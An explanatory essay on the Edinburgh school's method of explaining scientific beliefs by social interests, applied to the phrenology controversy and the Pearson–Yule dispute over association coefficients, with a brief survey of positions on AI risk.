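# Explaining AI risk beliefs by social interests: the Edinburgh school's method and its limits

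## What the Edinburgh school meant by explaining a belief through interests

An interest explanation accounts for why people accept or promote a belief by citing what the belief does for their goals or position. Such explanations are common in everyday talk, as when a tenant says that the landlord opposes rent control because he lives off rents. In the 1970s a small group of sociologists and historians at the University of Edinburgh, who became known as the Edinburgh school, made them into a method for studying science. They used it on beliefs that scientists still consider correct as well as on those they have given up. People who disagree about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) now often explain one another's views by money, careers or social circles, and the Edinburgh writers thought harder than most about what such explanations involve.

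The Edinburgh school started by asking why competent researchers with the same evidence draw different conclusions. In Britain in the early 1900s, for instance, biologists quarrelled for years over inheritance. The biometricians, led by Karl Pearson and W. F. R. Weldon, studied heredity statistically, measuring small differences across large populations. William Bateson and the other Mendelians traced distinct traits from parents to offspring. Each side could read the other's papers. If both had the same evidence, the evidence cannot explain their disagreement, and a historian has to look for a difference between the two groups.

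### The Science Studies Unit and the strong programme

The group worked at Edinburgh's Science Studies Unit, which the university set up to give science students a broader education. The Wolfson Foundation paid for the first five years, from 1966, according to EASST Review (2016). The first director, David Edge, had been a radio astronomer and then a BBC science producer. He hired David Bloor as philosopher, Barry Barnes as sociologist and Steven Shapin as historian; Donald MacKenzie came later, as a doctoral student. In *Interview with David Bloor* (Briatte, 2007), Bloor recalled that the three early recruits were about twenty-four and in their first jobs, and that all had some training in science. He thought this background was important because it disposed them to look for causes, where a more literary group might have looked for meanings.

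Bloor also named the project of explaining the content of scientific beliefs by causes, including social ones, the "strong programme". In *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976) he gave it four rules. The sociologist looks for the causes of beliefs, studies both true and false beliefs, explains both by the same kinds of cause, and accepts that these rules apply to sociology itself. The word "strong" referred to the programme's reach. Shapin recalled in *Here and Everywhere* (1995) that until then nearly everyone had accepted that sociologists might explain scientific errors and the state of scientific institutions, but had thought a sociology of genuine scientific knowledge impossible.

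Bloor's third rule, symmetry, is that beliefs judged true and beliefs judged false should be explained by the same kinds of cause. Take a Victorian physicist who believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the ether, which physicists have since rejected, and a present-day physicist who believes in electrons. A historian who follows the rule asks the same questions about both: what their teachers taught them, what their instruments showed, whom they trusted, and what they wanted the theory for. The existence of electrons isn't enough to explain the second physicist's belief, since plenty of true things go unbelieved. Bloor told Briatte that the rule calls for equal curiosity and even presupposes a division of beliefs into true and false, and that critics misread it as a claim that all beliefs are equally valid. Shapin likewise notes that someone can study the credibility of two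 beliefs by the same methods without holding them equally true.

### Barnes on knowledge as a tool

Barnes set out the theory in a short book for students, *Interests and the Growth of Knowledge* (1977). He began with the view of knowledge he wanted to replace, which he called the contemplative account. Edwards (1983), in *Barry Barnes, The Sociology of Relevance, and the Relevance of Sociology*, quotes the book's description of this view, in which knowledge comes best from "disinterested individuals, passively perceiving some aspect of reality", who then put what they have perceived into words. On this account, a valid description matches the world as a picture matches its subject. Social interests explain only why people fail to reach knowledge, because somebody gained by misrepresenting the facts or kept others from looking into them.

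In his own account, Barnes treats knowledge as a tool. Groups make representations of the world, accept them and pass them on in order to get things done, and their aims always include some prediction and control of nature. For example, a walker's map and a geologist's map of the same valley differ because their makers wanted different things from them. That difference doesn't make either map false, but either can turn out to be wrong, as when the walker sinks into a bog where the map shows firm ground. Barnes held that a group may always have to revise its beliefs in light of how the world outside society behaves, and he distinguished his view from idealism, the doctrine that reality depends on minds.

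People build new knowledge from what their culture already offers, such as older theories, techniques and comparisons. Barnes held that interests prompt this building in ways particular to a time and place. Ylikoski (2001), in *Understanding Interests and Causal Explanation*, stresses that Barnes did not see the connection as a logical one. One therefore cannot deduce a group's beliefs from its interests, and two groups that want the same thing may arrive at different doctrines because they have different cultural materials to work with. Ylikoski also points out a limit of the general theory. If all scientists want prediction and control, that shared interest cannot explain why some became biometricians and others Mendelians. To explain a particular episode, Barnes had to find the specific interests involved in it.

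Barnes used the word "ideology" for knowledge that concealed interests had helped to create or sustain. People present such knowledge as a way to predict or control something, but it also serves, less openly, to justify an arrangement or win others over. He agreed with Marx that capitalist ideology had distorted the otherwise competent economics of Adam Smith and David Ricardo. But according to Edwards, he also held that a bad ideology could produce good work and that the work could outlast it. His example was Pearson, whose statistics developed in close connection with his imperialism and his wish to control breeding among the lower classes. Statisticians who find those views repellent still use his methods.

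Barnes argued that, in general, knowledge does not come and go as interests change. Once an idea is part of a tradition, people with quite different purposes can take it up, and what began as ideology may gradually become science. The reasons a group welcomed an idea in 1900 may therefore explain very little about why anyone holds it now, and Barnes did not think they settled whether the idea is correct.

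The hard part was connecting a given belief with a given group's interest, which Marxist writers called the problem of imputation. The Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács recognized that people often do not do what their class interest would suggest, so he proposed an ideal class consciousness that would prevail only after the triumph of communism. Lewis Feuer, an American critic of Marxism, instead traced ideologies to what individuals see as their own advantage. Barnes thought that neither had seriously studied how beliefs develop in an actual society. He was much more impressed by Lucien Goldmann's work on Jansenism, a severe Catholic movement, among the legal nobility of seventeenth-century France. Even there, Edwards reports, Barnes found the links between the theology, the nobles' situation and Pascal's *Pensées* insufficiently worked out. From the start, then, he required more than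 a resemblance between what a group believes and what would suit it.

### What an interest is

The Edinburgh writers often used the word "interest" but rarely defined it. The philosopher Ylikoski searched their work for a definition and concluded that they had no special concept and relied on the ordinary one. In this sense, an interest is whatever would further a person's or group's goals in their situation.

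Suppose a student wants to become a doctor, and the medical school admits only applicants who have passed chemistry. Becoming a doctor is her goal, and she can hardly have that goal without knowing it. Passing chemistry is in her interest whether or not she has heard of the rule, because her interest depends on facts about the school and not on what she thinks. Her motive is whatever gets her to study. It may be the entry requirement, or she may simply like chemistry, in which case studying serves her interest, but the interest doesn't explain why she studies. Bias is a pull on judgement away from what the evidence supports. Her interest in passing might tempt her to cheat, or it might make her more careful with her experiments.

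Much of the hostility to interest explanations comes from confusing interest with bias. Ylikoski observes that scientists tend to bring up interests to explain why a rival has gone wrong, so they hear an accusation when a sociologist uses the word. MacKenzie denied making one. He wrote that describing research as directed at goals does not mean calling it inadequate or unscientific. Interests don't have to be selfish either. Someone whose goal is to save humankind may have an interest in ending world hunger.

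Groups also have interests, which can be of two kinds. Members of a profession may each gain from higher fees, and each can ask for them alone. But they can get a law that keeps out unlicensed competitors only by acting together. Firms and states are organised to act together and social classes mostly are not, so saying that a class pursued its interest is a stronger claim than saying the same of a company.

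The Edinburgh studies refer mainly to class, cognitive and professional interests. A class interest comes from a group's place in the social order. Manufacturers in a town where landowners hold all the offices stand to gain from the idea that talent rather than birth qualifies people to govern. A cognitive interest is a goal internal to research. A botanist who has to name plants on a hillside wants a classification based on features anyone can see, while a colleague who studies evolution wants one based on descent. The two may disagree about where a plant belongs even though neither stands to gain money or rank. A professional interest is a researcher's stake in the continued value of their existing skills, tools and reputation. The earth scientist Edward Bullard, whom Ylikoski quotes, described this kind of interest without using the term. He said that professionals resist an unorthodox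 view because they have learned to read a large body of data in the old way and have prepared lectures and perhaps written books on that basis. Rethinking it all in middle age means admitting, in his words, "a partially misspent youth".

It is less obvious how any of these could influence a person's beliefs, since nobody can decide to believe something because it would be useful. They can do so indirectly, because a researcher's interests affect which lines of work she pursues and therefore which evidence she sees. But the Edinburgh writers mostly tried to explain what people accept in public, not what they privately believe. They studied which theory a scientist endorses in print, when, how firmly, and before what audience. These are actions, and a person can have many kinds of reasons for them. A scientist can keep working on a theory without accepting it, or say nothing until more results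 come in, so the decision to take a stand also needs explaining.

### Why the evidence seemed to leave room

Interests would have little to explain if the evidence always settled which theory to accept. Philosophers call the choice between theories underdetermined when the available evidence is compatible with more than one and logic alone cannot decide between them. One reason this happens is that scientists test hypotheses together. When a prediction fails, they can blame the main theory, a side assumption or the instrument, or conclude that a law is sound but covers fewer cases than they had thought. Repeating the experiment may not settle the matter either. In his later book on the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, Barnes used a study by the sociologist Harry Collins of a reported detection of gravity waves. Physicists who wanted to check the report insisted on building improved equipment.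 That was sensible, but when a different apparatus gives a different result, scientists still have to judge which apparatus to trust.

People need judgement to apply rules of method. In an example Shapin borrows from Collins, the right way to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 is "10" in an arithmetic class, but more likely "who do we appreciate?" at an American sports ground. Similarly, a new observation does not determine how researchers should treat it. They may count it for or against a theory, set it aside, or keep it for later, and Shapin holds that their community's purposes decide which they do. The Edinburgh writers therefore saw a role for interests in explaining disputes. Everyone in a dispute faces the same natural world, so it cannot account for their differences, but their purposes may well differ.

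Philosophers of science often took this as a more sweeping claim than it was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) describes Barnes, Shapin and Collins as arguing that social factors determined scientific judgement, and philosophers as responding by trying to admit some social influence while defending the standing of science. Bloor objected strongly to that reading, telling Briatte that nobody could defend it as an account of the strong programme if it meant that evidence does not influence scientists. Shapin held that social life is a condition of having scientific knowledge, because people must share standards and trust one another's reports before anything can count as a fact.

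However, underdetermination shows only that interests could have decided a dispute, and a historian still has to find out whether they did. Two theories may both be compatible with the data while the data support one of them much better. Where people do have to use judgement, they can differ for reasons unrelated to what they stand to gain, such as having seen different data or learned to trust different instruments. Ylikoski warns against assuming that every scientific disagreement comes from conflicting goals.

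### Technical factors first

In a scientific controversy, Barnes wrote in 1977, "technical factors and esoteric professional interests must always be looked to first", where "esoteric" means internal to the specialists' own world. It is therefore a mistake, though a common one, to think that members of the Edinburgh school went straight to class and politics. Barnes was discussing his study with MacKenzie of the dispute between the biometricians and the Mendelians. They asked whether the two sides had access to different evidence, and found that they did not. The two sides differed in training and skill, but these differences seemed too small to produce such different theories. Barnes and MacKenzie also found no technical reason why the disputants should not have waited for more results, or agreed that each theory might be right about a different kind of evolutionary change. They turned to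 the wider society only after considering these possibilities.

This is an argument by elimination, so it depends on how well Barnes and MacKenzie searched for technical differences. A historian who finds one they missed, or shows that one they dismissed was larger than they thought, removes much of the need for a social explanation. The social explanation also has to fit the people involved. Even if it works for Pearson, whose politics are well documented, it is not obvious how it would cover Weldon, who had his own quarrel with Bateson.

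Explanations based on class interests were prominent in the late 1970s, especially in Shapin's study of phrenology and MacKenzie's study of British statistics. According to Ylikoski, they disappeared from the field's literature soon after 1980 because its own case studies showed that class explained little about the detail of scientific episodes. Shapin and MacKenzie continued to write about interests, but without reference to class.

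### Positions on AI risk

An AI risk position is a view on how likely advanced AI is to cause catastrophe or extinction, and how much priority that risk deserves. Some people consider catastrophe a serious possibility because developers may build systems more capable than humans before anyone knows how to control them. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, hold this view, as do most AI safety researchers and many people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Others consider such a catastrophe very unlikely, or too speculative to guide policy. They include Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award in computing with Hinton and Bengio, and many engineers and investors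 who worry more that fear will slow a useful technology. A third group, especially scholars of AI ethics such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender and civil rights groups, gives priority to harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and poor treatment of workers, and often regards talk of extinction as a distraction from them. These views can overlap, since a person can fear catastrophe and also want strict rules against discriminatory software. Those who fear catastrophe also disagree widely about how probable it is and whether to stop building the systems or build them more carefully.

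## Phrenology in Edinburgh: Shapin's explanation and Cantor's objections

Phrenology was a theory of the mind whose followers claimed to read people's characters from the shape of their heads. Franz Joseph Gall, a physician in Vienna, developed it in the 1790s, and by the 1820s Edinburgh was the main centre for its study in Britain. Professors and reviewers in the city attacked it, while lawyers, businessmen and many doctors joined a society to promote it. Shapin used this quarrel as a case study in explaining a scientific dispute sociologically.

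### What phrenologists claimed

Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, reduces Gall's theory to three principles: the brain is the organ of the mind; it consists of separate organs, each serving one mental faculty; and the size of an organ measures the power of its faculty. To read a living person's head, phrenologists also had to assume that the outside of the skull follows the shape of the brain.

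Gall listed twenty-seven faculties. Davie (2015), in *The Greatest Discovery Ever Communicated to Mankind*, describes a scheme in which the propensities that people share with animals, such as Combativeness, lay at the back of the head, sentiments such as Veneration at the top, and the intellectual faculties at the front. George Combe, the Edinburgh lawyer who became phrenology's chief promoter in Britain, examined an eighteen-year-old prisoner at Newcastle in 1835. He found Destructiveness very large and Acquisitiveness large, and guessed that the boy had committed an assault connected with women. Combe added that the boy might also have stolen, "although I think this less probable".

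Such a reading would have been hard to disprove, because one large organ could offset another and phrenologists also allowed for a person's temperament and general activity. The philosopher William Hamilton, who became their most persistent critic in Edinburgh, concluded that single heads were useless as evidence for or against the theory. He therefore looked for general claims he could check by weighing brains and opening skulls.

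### The dispute, 1803 to 1828

The *Edinburgh Review*, the leading periodical of the reform-minded Whig party, first discussed Gall's ideas in 1803, in an article by the philosopher Thomas Brown. The serious dispute started after 1814, when Johann Spurzheim, who had been Gall's assistant until they fell out in 1813, came to Britain to lecture. Spurzheim added new faculties, including Hope and Conscientiousness, and taught that people could strengthen or restrain the faculties they were born with. These changes made the theory far more useful to anyone who wanted to reform schools or prisons.

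In June 1815 John Gordon, an Edinburgh anatomist, reviewed Gall and Spurzheim in the same periodical and found "gross errors, extravagant absurdities". (Gieryn quotes these words but dates them to 1803.) Spurzheim travelled to Edinburgh the next year to answer him, and dissected brains before audiences that included Gordon. Combe, a brewer's son, had read Gordon's review and agreed with it. He began to change his mind when he saw Spurzheim dissect a brain at a dinner party, and became a convert after further observations of his own.

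Combe, his brother Andrew and several friends founded the Edinburgh Phrenological Society in February 1820. According to Kaufman and Blomfield, in *The Museums of the Edinburgh Phrenological Society*, it eventually had over 600 members, about 100 of them from the medical profession. Its opponents were most active in the mid-1820s. Hamilton, then the university's professor of universal history, read papers against phrenology to the Royal Society of Edinburgh in December 1825 and February 1826. Later that year Francis Jeffrey attacked Combe's *System of Phrenology* in the *Edinburgh Review*. He asked why there was an organ for the love of children and none for the love of horses. Combe replied at great length, and in 1828 published *The Constitution of Man*, which applied phrenology to morals and society and sold hundreds of thousands of copies.

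### Shapin's explanation of 1975

Three consecutive articles on the dispute appeared in a 1975 issue of *Annals of Science*. The historian Geoffrey Cantor first described the arguments on each side, Shapin responded with a social explanation, and Cantor answered him. In *Phrenological Knowledge and the Social Structure of Early Nineteenth-Century Edinburgh*, Shapin (1975) argued against historians who treat ideas as developing independently of society. He proposed to explain the course of the conflict by how the ideas served the people in Edinburgh who used them.

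Shapin began by comparing the Phrenological Society's members with those of elite bodies such as the Royal Society of Edinburgh, the subject of his doctoral thesis, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*. This method is called prosopography, or collective biography. Historians record the same facts, such as occupation and rank, about everyone on a list and compare the totals with those for another list. Landowners, senior lawyers and professors had the most influence in the Royal Society. The phrenologists came more from the commercial and professional middle classes, who were growing richer but still had little say in the city's institutions.

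Shapin then asked what each group stood to gain. Phrenology appealed to people outside the elite because it treated talent as a matter of one's own brain, so birth and precedent counted for little. It also supplied arguments for changing schools, prisons and asylums. Anyone could learn it without a medical degree, and Combe encouraged this, telling his audiences in 1818 to "observe nature for yourselves". But Davie notes that Combe thought the improvement of the working class had natural limits and that the poor needed the guidance of their social superiors. Middle-class readers could therefore use phrenology both to challenge the privileges of those above them and to justify their own authority over those below.

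The university's professors had something to lose if phrenology was accepted, because anatomists taught the structure of the body and moral philosophers taught the mind, and phrenologists claimed to have replaced both subjects with one science. Hamilton told students in his lectures that the psychology he taught, which relied on examining one's own consciousness, and the psychology founded on Gall's organs were "mere foolishness to each other", so establishing one meant overthrowing the other.

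The argument depends heavily on the membership comparison. Suppose, with invented figures, that merchants made up 30 per cent of a phrenological society's 120 members and 5 per cent of a royal society's. That difference calls for an explanation. Yet only 36 merchants joined the phrenological society. If the city had 1,500 merchants, the other 1,464 stayed away despite having the same class interest. That interest might explain why phrenology attracted more support in one class than in another, but not why these 36 merchants took it up and the rest did not.

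A royal society elects its fellows, so the small number of merchants on its list may show only whom the fellows were willing to admit, not what merchants or fellows thought of phrenology. A better comparison would be another society that was as easy to join as the phrenologists' own, or a list of people who had publicly rejected the theory.

### Cantor's objections

In *A critique of Shapin's social interpretation of the Edinburgh phrenology debate*, Cantor (1975) accepted many aspects of Shapin's historical thesis but denied that Shapin had explained the debate.

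Cantor argued in part that the social pattern had exceptions. Some are easy to find. Sir George Mackenzie, who published *Illustrations of Phrenology* in 1820, was a baronet. James L'Amy and James Simpson, two early members whom Kaufman and Blomfield mention, were advocates, the senior branch of the Scottish legal profession. Among phrenology's opponents, Hamilton was not the secure insider that the pattern predicts, since he had lost the 1820 competition for the chair of moral philosophy because he was a Whig. Party politics does not separate the two camps either. The Whig *Edinburgh Review* was hostile to Spurzheim, and its Tory rival, *Blackwood's*, printed an equally hostile letter (indexed in Science in the Nineteenth-Century Periodical's *The Craniological Controversy*).

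Exceptions like these need not refute a claim about proportions, and the agreement of Whig and Tory reviewers fits the idea that established people united to defend their position. But some members are hard to classify. William Ramsay Henderson left the residue of his estate to promote phrenology. His father had started as a seed merchant and became Lord Provost, the head of the city's government, and first president of a bank. One historian could reasonably count the son among the rising middle class and another among the city's rulers. If enough members are like Henderson, the result of the comparison depends on how the historian chooses to classify them.

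Cantor also objected that Shapin had offered a correlation as an explanation. Even if phrenologists came mostly from outside the elite, something other than their interests may have led them to phrenology. Training is the obvious candidate. Most merchants and solicitors had never dissected a brain, and might have believed Spurzheim because they could not tell where he went wrong. Hamilton explained his opponents in much the same way, saying that many of them were able people, some of them his friends, and that nobody should be blamed for accepting facts "so strenuously asserted". Barnes's own rule was to look for such technical differences before turning to the wider society. Training can't be the full explanation, because about one member in six came from the medical profession. To separate the two explanations, a historian would have to compare people with similar training but different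 social positions, such as doctors with and without university posts.

There were also intellectual differences. Dyde (2014) argues in *George Combe and common sense* that phrenologists adapted their arguments to compete with the common sense school, the established Scottish philosophy of mind. Someone brought up on that philosophy had reasons other than class to resist Combe, although a professor who taught it also had a professional interest in it.

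Cantor objected that the link between the two conflicts was vague, most of all where Shapin wrote that the intellectual conflict "reflected" the social one. He pointed out that Shapin's occasional use of this word weakens some of his claims. It might mean only that the two conflicts divided the city along roughly the same line. It might mean that people chose a side in the intellectual conflict because of their place in the social one, or that the social conflict influenced what anatomists said about the brain. The membership lists are evidence for the first reading. The second needs evidence about how particular people made up their minds, and the third needs evidence from the anatomy.

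### Interests in the dissecting room

In *The Politics of Observation* (1979), Shapin argued that social interests had influenced what people on each side observed when they examined brains and skulls. This claim is much stronger than the one about membership, and it partly answers Cantor's complaint about vagueness because it concerns particular observations.

One of these disputes was about the structure of the brain. Phrenologists needed the brain to be a collection of distinct organs. Gall and Spurzheim dissected it by following bundles of fibres outward towards the surface, which made its parts easier to see as separate. Gordon, who did not need the organs to be separate, wrote a book in 1817 to show that other anatomists had already made all of Gall and Spurzheim's discoveries, and had even used the same method of dissection. He also complained that most of Spurzheim's spectators had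 never before seen one of the structures he showed them, and so could not judge the demonstration. Spurzheim answered by printing the names of medical men who had attended. Later anatomists took at least Gall and Spurzheim's work on the fibres seriously, so the phrenologists' interest in distinct parts may have helped them see something real.

Phrenologists and their critics also argued over the frontal sinuses, which are hollow spaces in the bone of the forehead, between its outer and inner plates. Where there is a sinus, the plates are not parallel, so a bump on the outside is no evidence of the shape of the brain behind it. The phrenologists had placed many of their smallest organs in this area, with Form, Size, Weight, Colour, Order and Number side by side along the eyebrows. Hamilton counted sixteen organs that the sinuses made uncertain, nearly half the total.

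Gall first replied that the plates stay parallel even where there is a sinus. He later said that many men have no sinus and that women almost never have one. Spurzheim wrote in one work that the cavities occur only in old people or after chronic insanity, though elsewhere he admitted that they made one or two organs harder to judge. Hamilton inspected several hundred skulls and reported a sinus in every one. He found that the sinuses varied greatly in size and that their size could not be estimated from outside. They also did not grow steadily with age, since the smallest he ever saw was in the skull of a woman of a hundred.

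Hamilton's best argument did not depend on the exact count. For years phrenologists had reported that the bumps over the sinuses matched people's characters, just as bumps elsewhere on the head did. But a bump over a sinus could not reveal the size of a brain organ. If phrenologists found agreement there too, their way of comparing heads with characters would find agreement anywhere. He called phrenology "a mere leaden rule, which bends to whatever it is applied". Some phrenologists told him they would give up the organs above the eyes and keep the others. He compared them to a mathematician whose method of solving equations has failed every test, and who defends it by pointing to the equations nobody has tried it on.

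Interests could have influenced these observations. A phrenologist had a reason to treat a small cavity as negligible and a large one as a sign of age or disease, and Hamilton, who wrote that he had "undertaken to assassinate Phrenology", had a reason to count them all. These interests also explain why anyone examined several hundred foreheads when, by Hamilton's account, anatomists had paid the sinuses little attention. They do not explain the cavities he found, which were there whatever his motive, and he invited others to check. Modern anatomists find frontal sinuses in most adults and none in a small minority, so Hamilton overstated his result, but Spurzheim was much further from the truth.

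Hamilton also made mistakes. Gall had placed the sexual appetite in the cerebellum, the smaller part of the brain at the back of the skull, and held that the cerebellum was proportionally smaller in females. Hamilton weighed the cerebellum against the rest of the brain and found the opposite, with an average ratio of about 1 to 7.6 in women and 1 to 8.4 in men. He concluded from this and other weighings that the cerebellum governs nutrition, which is wrong, and that it is needed for voluntary movement, which is closer to the modern view. A historian who used interests to explain only the phrenologists' errors would have to say why Hamilton's errors need a different treatment.

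### A contest over science, or over personal standing

Gieryn, writing about the same dispute, asks why phrenologists failed to win acceptance as scientists. He attributes this to "boundary-work", in which scientists publicly describe science in ways that exclude their rivals. Combe's critics said that a scientist keeps religion out of his work, makes claims precise enough to test, and submits them to experts. Each requirement counted against Combe. He offered phrenology as a foundation for true Christianity. When Hamilton confronted him with the figures for the cerebellum, he answered that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. When Hamilton challenged him to name one practising anatomist who would stake his reputation on phrenology, Combe said that most experts had already expressed their contempt and could not judge fairly.

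In Gieryn's account, the anatomists were protecting their authority and had reason to fear that churchmen angered by phrenology would turn on other scientists. They succeeded in defending their authority. The Edinburgh School of Arts refused phrenologists its lecture halls, the Royal Society of Edinburgh rarely let them debate there, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not give Combe a phrenological section. Physiologists adopted some of Gall's ideas but still excluded Combe. Gieryn does not accuse the critics of bad faith, because science does have the features they emphasised.

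This explanation requires only a professional interest, not class conflict, and it fits the exclusions well but the critics less well. Hamilton and Jeffrey, the two critics Gieryn quotes most, had no anatomical careers to protect. Hamilton had studied medicine for a year or so before he turned to law and philosophy, and Jeffrey was a lawyer and an editor. They may have defended expert authority because they valued it, or because they belonged to the same social circle as the anatomists.

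The historian John van Wyhe, in *Hamilton on Phrenology*, rejects Shapin's class explanation and suggests that Hamilton attacked phrenology to advance himself. In 1836 Hamilton won the university's chair of logic against several rivals, including Combe, and van Wyhe thinks that his attacks on phrenology may have helped. Van Wyhe is rightly cautious about this, because the appointment came ten years after the attacks and so is poor evidence of why Hamilton made them. He also mentions the Whigs' victory in 1832, which would have helped a Whig candidate.

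Van Wyhe makes a broader case about the phrenologists themselves in *Was Phrenology a Reform Science?* (2004) and in a book of the same year. As Sysling summarizes the disagreement in *Science and self-assessment* (2018), Shapin and the historian Roger Cooter treated phrenology as a science of reform, which the rising middle classes used to demand changes and to secure a place for themselves. Van Wyhe objects that many phrenologists never called for reform and that some used the theory for conservative causes. He calls it a science of "personal authority", because whoever mastered it could speak as an expert on other people's characters and use that authority to support any cause.

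This is still an interest explanation, but the interest belongs to individuals. It easily accounts for the support of a baronet or a Lord Provost's son, who could enjoy being an authority as much as any solicitor. It has more trouble explaining the pattern Shapin started from, that phrenology appealed more to one part of Edinburgh society than to another, if nearly everyone can use extra authority. One could reply that professors already had authority and outsiders did not, but that brings back much of Shapin's account.

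### A belief now thought false

Scientists today accept that the brain is the organ of the mind and that many mental functions depend more on some regions than on others, but they reject Gall's list of faculties and the reading of character from the skull. The Edinburgh evidence supports a modest social explanation of these rejected beliefs. People outside the elite had uses for phrenology that professors did not, and this probably helped it spread among them and survive Hamilton's evidence from skulls. It is still uncertain how much of its success was due to those uses, and how much to Spurzheim's skill at dissection or his listeners' lack of training.

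Even a much firmer result would not have vindicated Bloor's symmetry between true and false beliefs, because nearly everyone already accepted that social interests could explain scientific errors. A traditional historian could accept everything Shapin wrote about Combe and still maintain that Hamilton rejected phrenology because he had looked inside the skulls. Shapin's explanation also covers Hamilton, but Hamilton's interests and the better evidence both favored rejecting phrenology, so we cannot tell from his case how much each contributed. A harder test would be to explain a dispute over a method that scientists still use, between people who had the same training and could work from the same numbers.

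## The Pearson–Yule dispute: MacKenzie's explanation of a quarrel in statistics

Between 1900 and 1913 Karl Pearson and George Udny Yule quarrelled over how to measure the connection between two characteristics that people either have or lack, such as vaccination and recovery from smallpox. Yule had learned statistics from Pearson at University College London and worked there as his assistant in the 1890s. He argued largely by recalculating Pearson's published tables, so the two men differed far less in training and data than Edinburgh's phrenologists and anatomists had. MacKenzie explained their disagreement in the article *Statistical Theory and Social Interests* (1978) and the book *Statistics in Britain, 1865–1930* (1981). He traced Pearson's choice of method to eugenics, the programme of improving a population by influencing which of its members have children.

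### Three numbers from one table

Suppose, with invented figures, that a hospital treats 100 vaccinated and 100 unvaccinated smallpox patients.

| | Recovered | Died | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated | a = 90 | b = 10 | 100 |
| Unvaccinated | c = 60 | d = 40 | 100 |

Vaccination plainly goes with recovery here. But a statistician who wants to compare this hospital with others may want a single number for how closely the two go together. If vaccination made no difference, the ratio of recoveries to deaths would be the same in both rows, and ad would equal bc. In 1900 Yule proposed a coefficient based on the gap between these two products:

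Q = (ad − bc) / (ad + bc)

For this table Q is (3,600 − 600) / (3,600 + 600), or about 0.71. Q is 0 when there is no association and 1 when either b or c is zero. It would therefore be 1 if every vaccinated patient recovered, whatever happened to the unvaccinated patients. Yule did not derive Q from any theory. In his textbook, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, he wrote that many formulas would meet the same requirements and that Q was perhaps the simplest.

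Another possibility is to use the ordinary correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely two measured quantities rise and fall together. Score each patient 1 or 0 for vaccination and 1 or 0 for recovery, and the correlation between the scores is the coefficient now called phi:

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

Phi here is 3,000 / 8,660, or about 0.35. It can reach 1 only if b and c are both zero, which would mean that every vaccinated patient recovered and every unvaccinated one died.

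Pearson's coefficient of 1900, which statisticians later called tetrachoric, estimates an unobserved correlation. He assumed that each pair of categories comes from cutting a continuous scale at some point. For smallpox, he labelled the two scales "degree of effective vaccination" and "strength to resist small-pox when incurred". He also assumed that people's positions on the two scales together follow a two-dimensional normal distribution, or bell curve.

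In the invented table, half the patients count as vaccinated, so the cut on the vaccination scale falls at the average. Three-quarters recover, so the cut on the resistance scale falls about 0.67 standard deviations below the average. If the scales were unrelated, 37.5 per cent of all patients would be both vaccinated and recovered, but the table has 45 per cent. A stronger positive correlation between the scales puts more patients in both groups, and the tetrachoric coefficient is the correlation that gives 45 per cent, about 0.57. Calculating it by hand was slow, because Pearson's solution was an infinite series, and Yule found that even twelve terms might hardly be enough.

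### What the four counts leave open

The three results differ because the coefficients measure different things. Q depends only on the odds of recovery, which are 9 to 1 for vaccinated patients and 3 to 2 for the others. Phi measures how well vaccination predicts recovery in this particular mix of patients. The tetrachoric coefficient describes the correlation between two supposed scales, and the table cannot show whether those scales exist. A four-cell table has only three independent proportions, and Pearson's model has three adjustable quantities (two cuts and a correlation), so it fits any such table perfectly, provided no cell is empty.

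One can still compare how the coefficients behave when circumstances change. Suppose the hospital admits 1,000 unvaccinated patients instead of 100, and 60 per cent of them still recover. Q stays at 0.71, but phi falls to about 0.18 and the tetrachoric coefficient to about 0.46. If vaccination protects patients as well as before, Q's stability seems a good reason to prefer it.

But suppose that the heights of fathers and sons follow a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5, and that a researcher has recorded only whether each man is "tall". If tall means above average, Yule's Q is 0.60. If it means the tallest tenth, Q is 0.71, although nothing about the families has changed. Pearson's tetrachoric coefficient is clearly better for this problem, because it is 0.5 in both cases, the same correlation the researcher would have found by measuring everyone.

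In *On the Methods of Measuring Association Between Two Attributes* (1912), Yule showed that the choice mattered for real epidemics by comparing smallpox records from Sheffield, Leicester and two London hospitals.

| | Sheffield | Leicester | London hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated who recovered | 95% | 99% | 92% |
| Unvaccinated who recovered | 50% | 88% | 56% |
| Q | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
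| Phi | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.41 |

The association in Leicester is nearly as strong as in Sheffield when measured by Q, but by phi it is the weakest of the three. Leicester had a mild epidemic and a strong movement against vaccination, so it had few deaths and many unvaccinated patients. Yule thought a measure of association should not depend on how energetically local authorities enforced vaccination laws. This is a judgement about what the measure is for, and the records cannot confirm or refute it.

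### The controversy from 1900 to 1913

When Pearson published his coefficient in 1900, a few months after Yule published Q, he praised the "extreme elegance and simplicity" of Yule's formula. Pearson's coefficient was for characteristics that people can put in order but cannot easily measure, such as coat colour in horses, which might depend on the amount of a pigment in the hair. He warned that it was hard to find data that really followed the normal distribution. He tried the method on the heights of fathers and sons, which he thought were about as close to normal as one could hope for, and found that cutting the data at different points gave results that differed by more than chance would explain.

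Yule complained that Pearson forgot this warning within weeks. In his next memoir, Pearson applied the coefficient to eye colour and called the results correlations without qualification. In 1909 the anthropologist Franz Boas suggested using phi, and Pearson answered that it was "not a true correlation", apparently meaning that phi differed from his own coefficient. In 1911 David Heron, who worked for Pearson, attacked both Q and phi in *Biometrika*, which Pearson edited. He objected that Q varied with where one cut the scale. Yule answered that one might as well reject the geometric mean because it differs from the arithmetic mean.

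Yule's 1912 paper was partly a reply to Heron. He rejected Pearson's assumption for vaccination and death. People who have died of smallpox, he wrote, "are all equally dead", and no unvaccinated person is more unvaccinated than another. In such cases, he argued, Pearson's method gave "a hypothetical correlation between supposititious variables".

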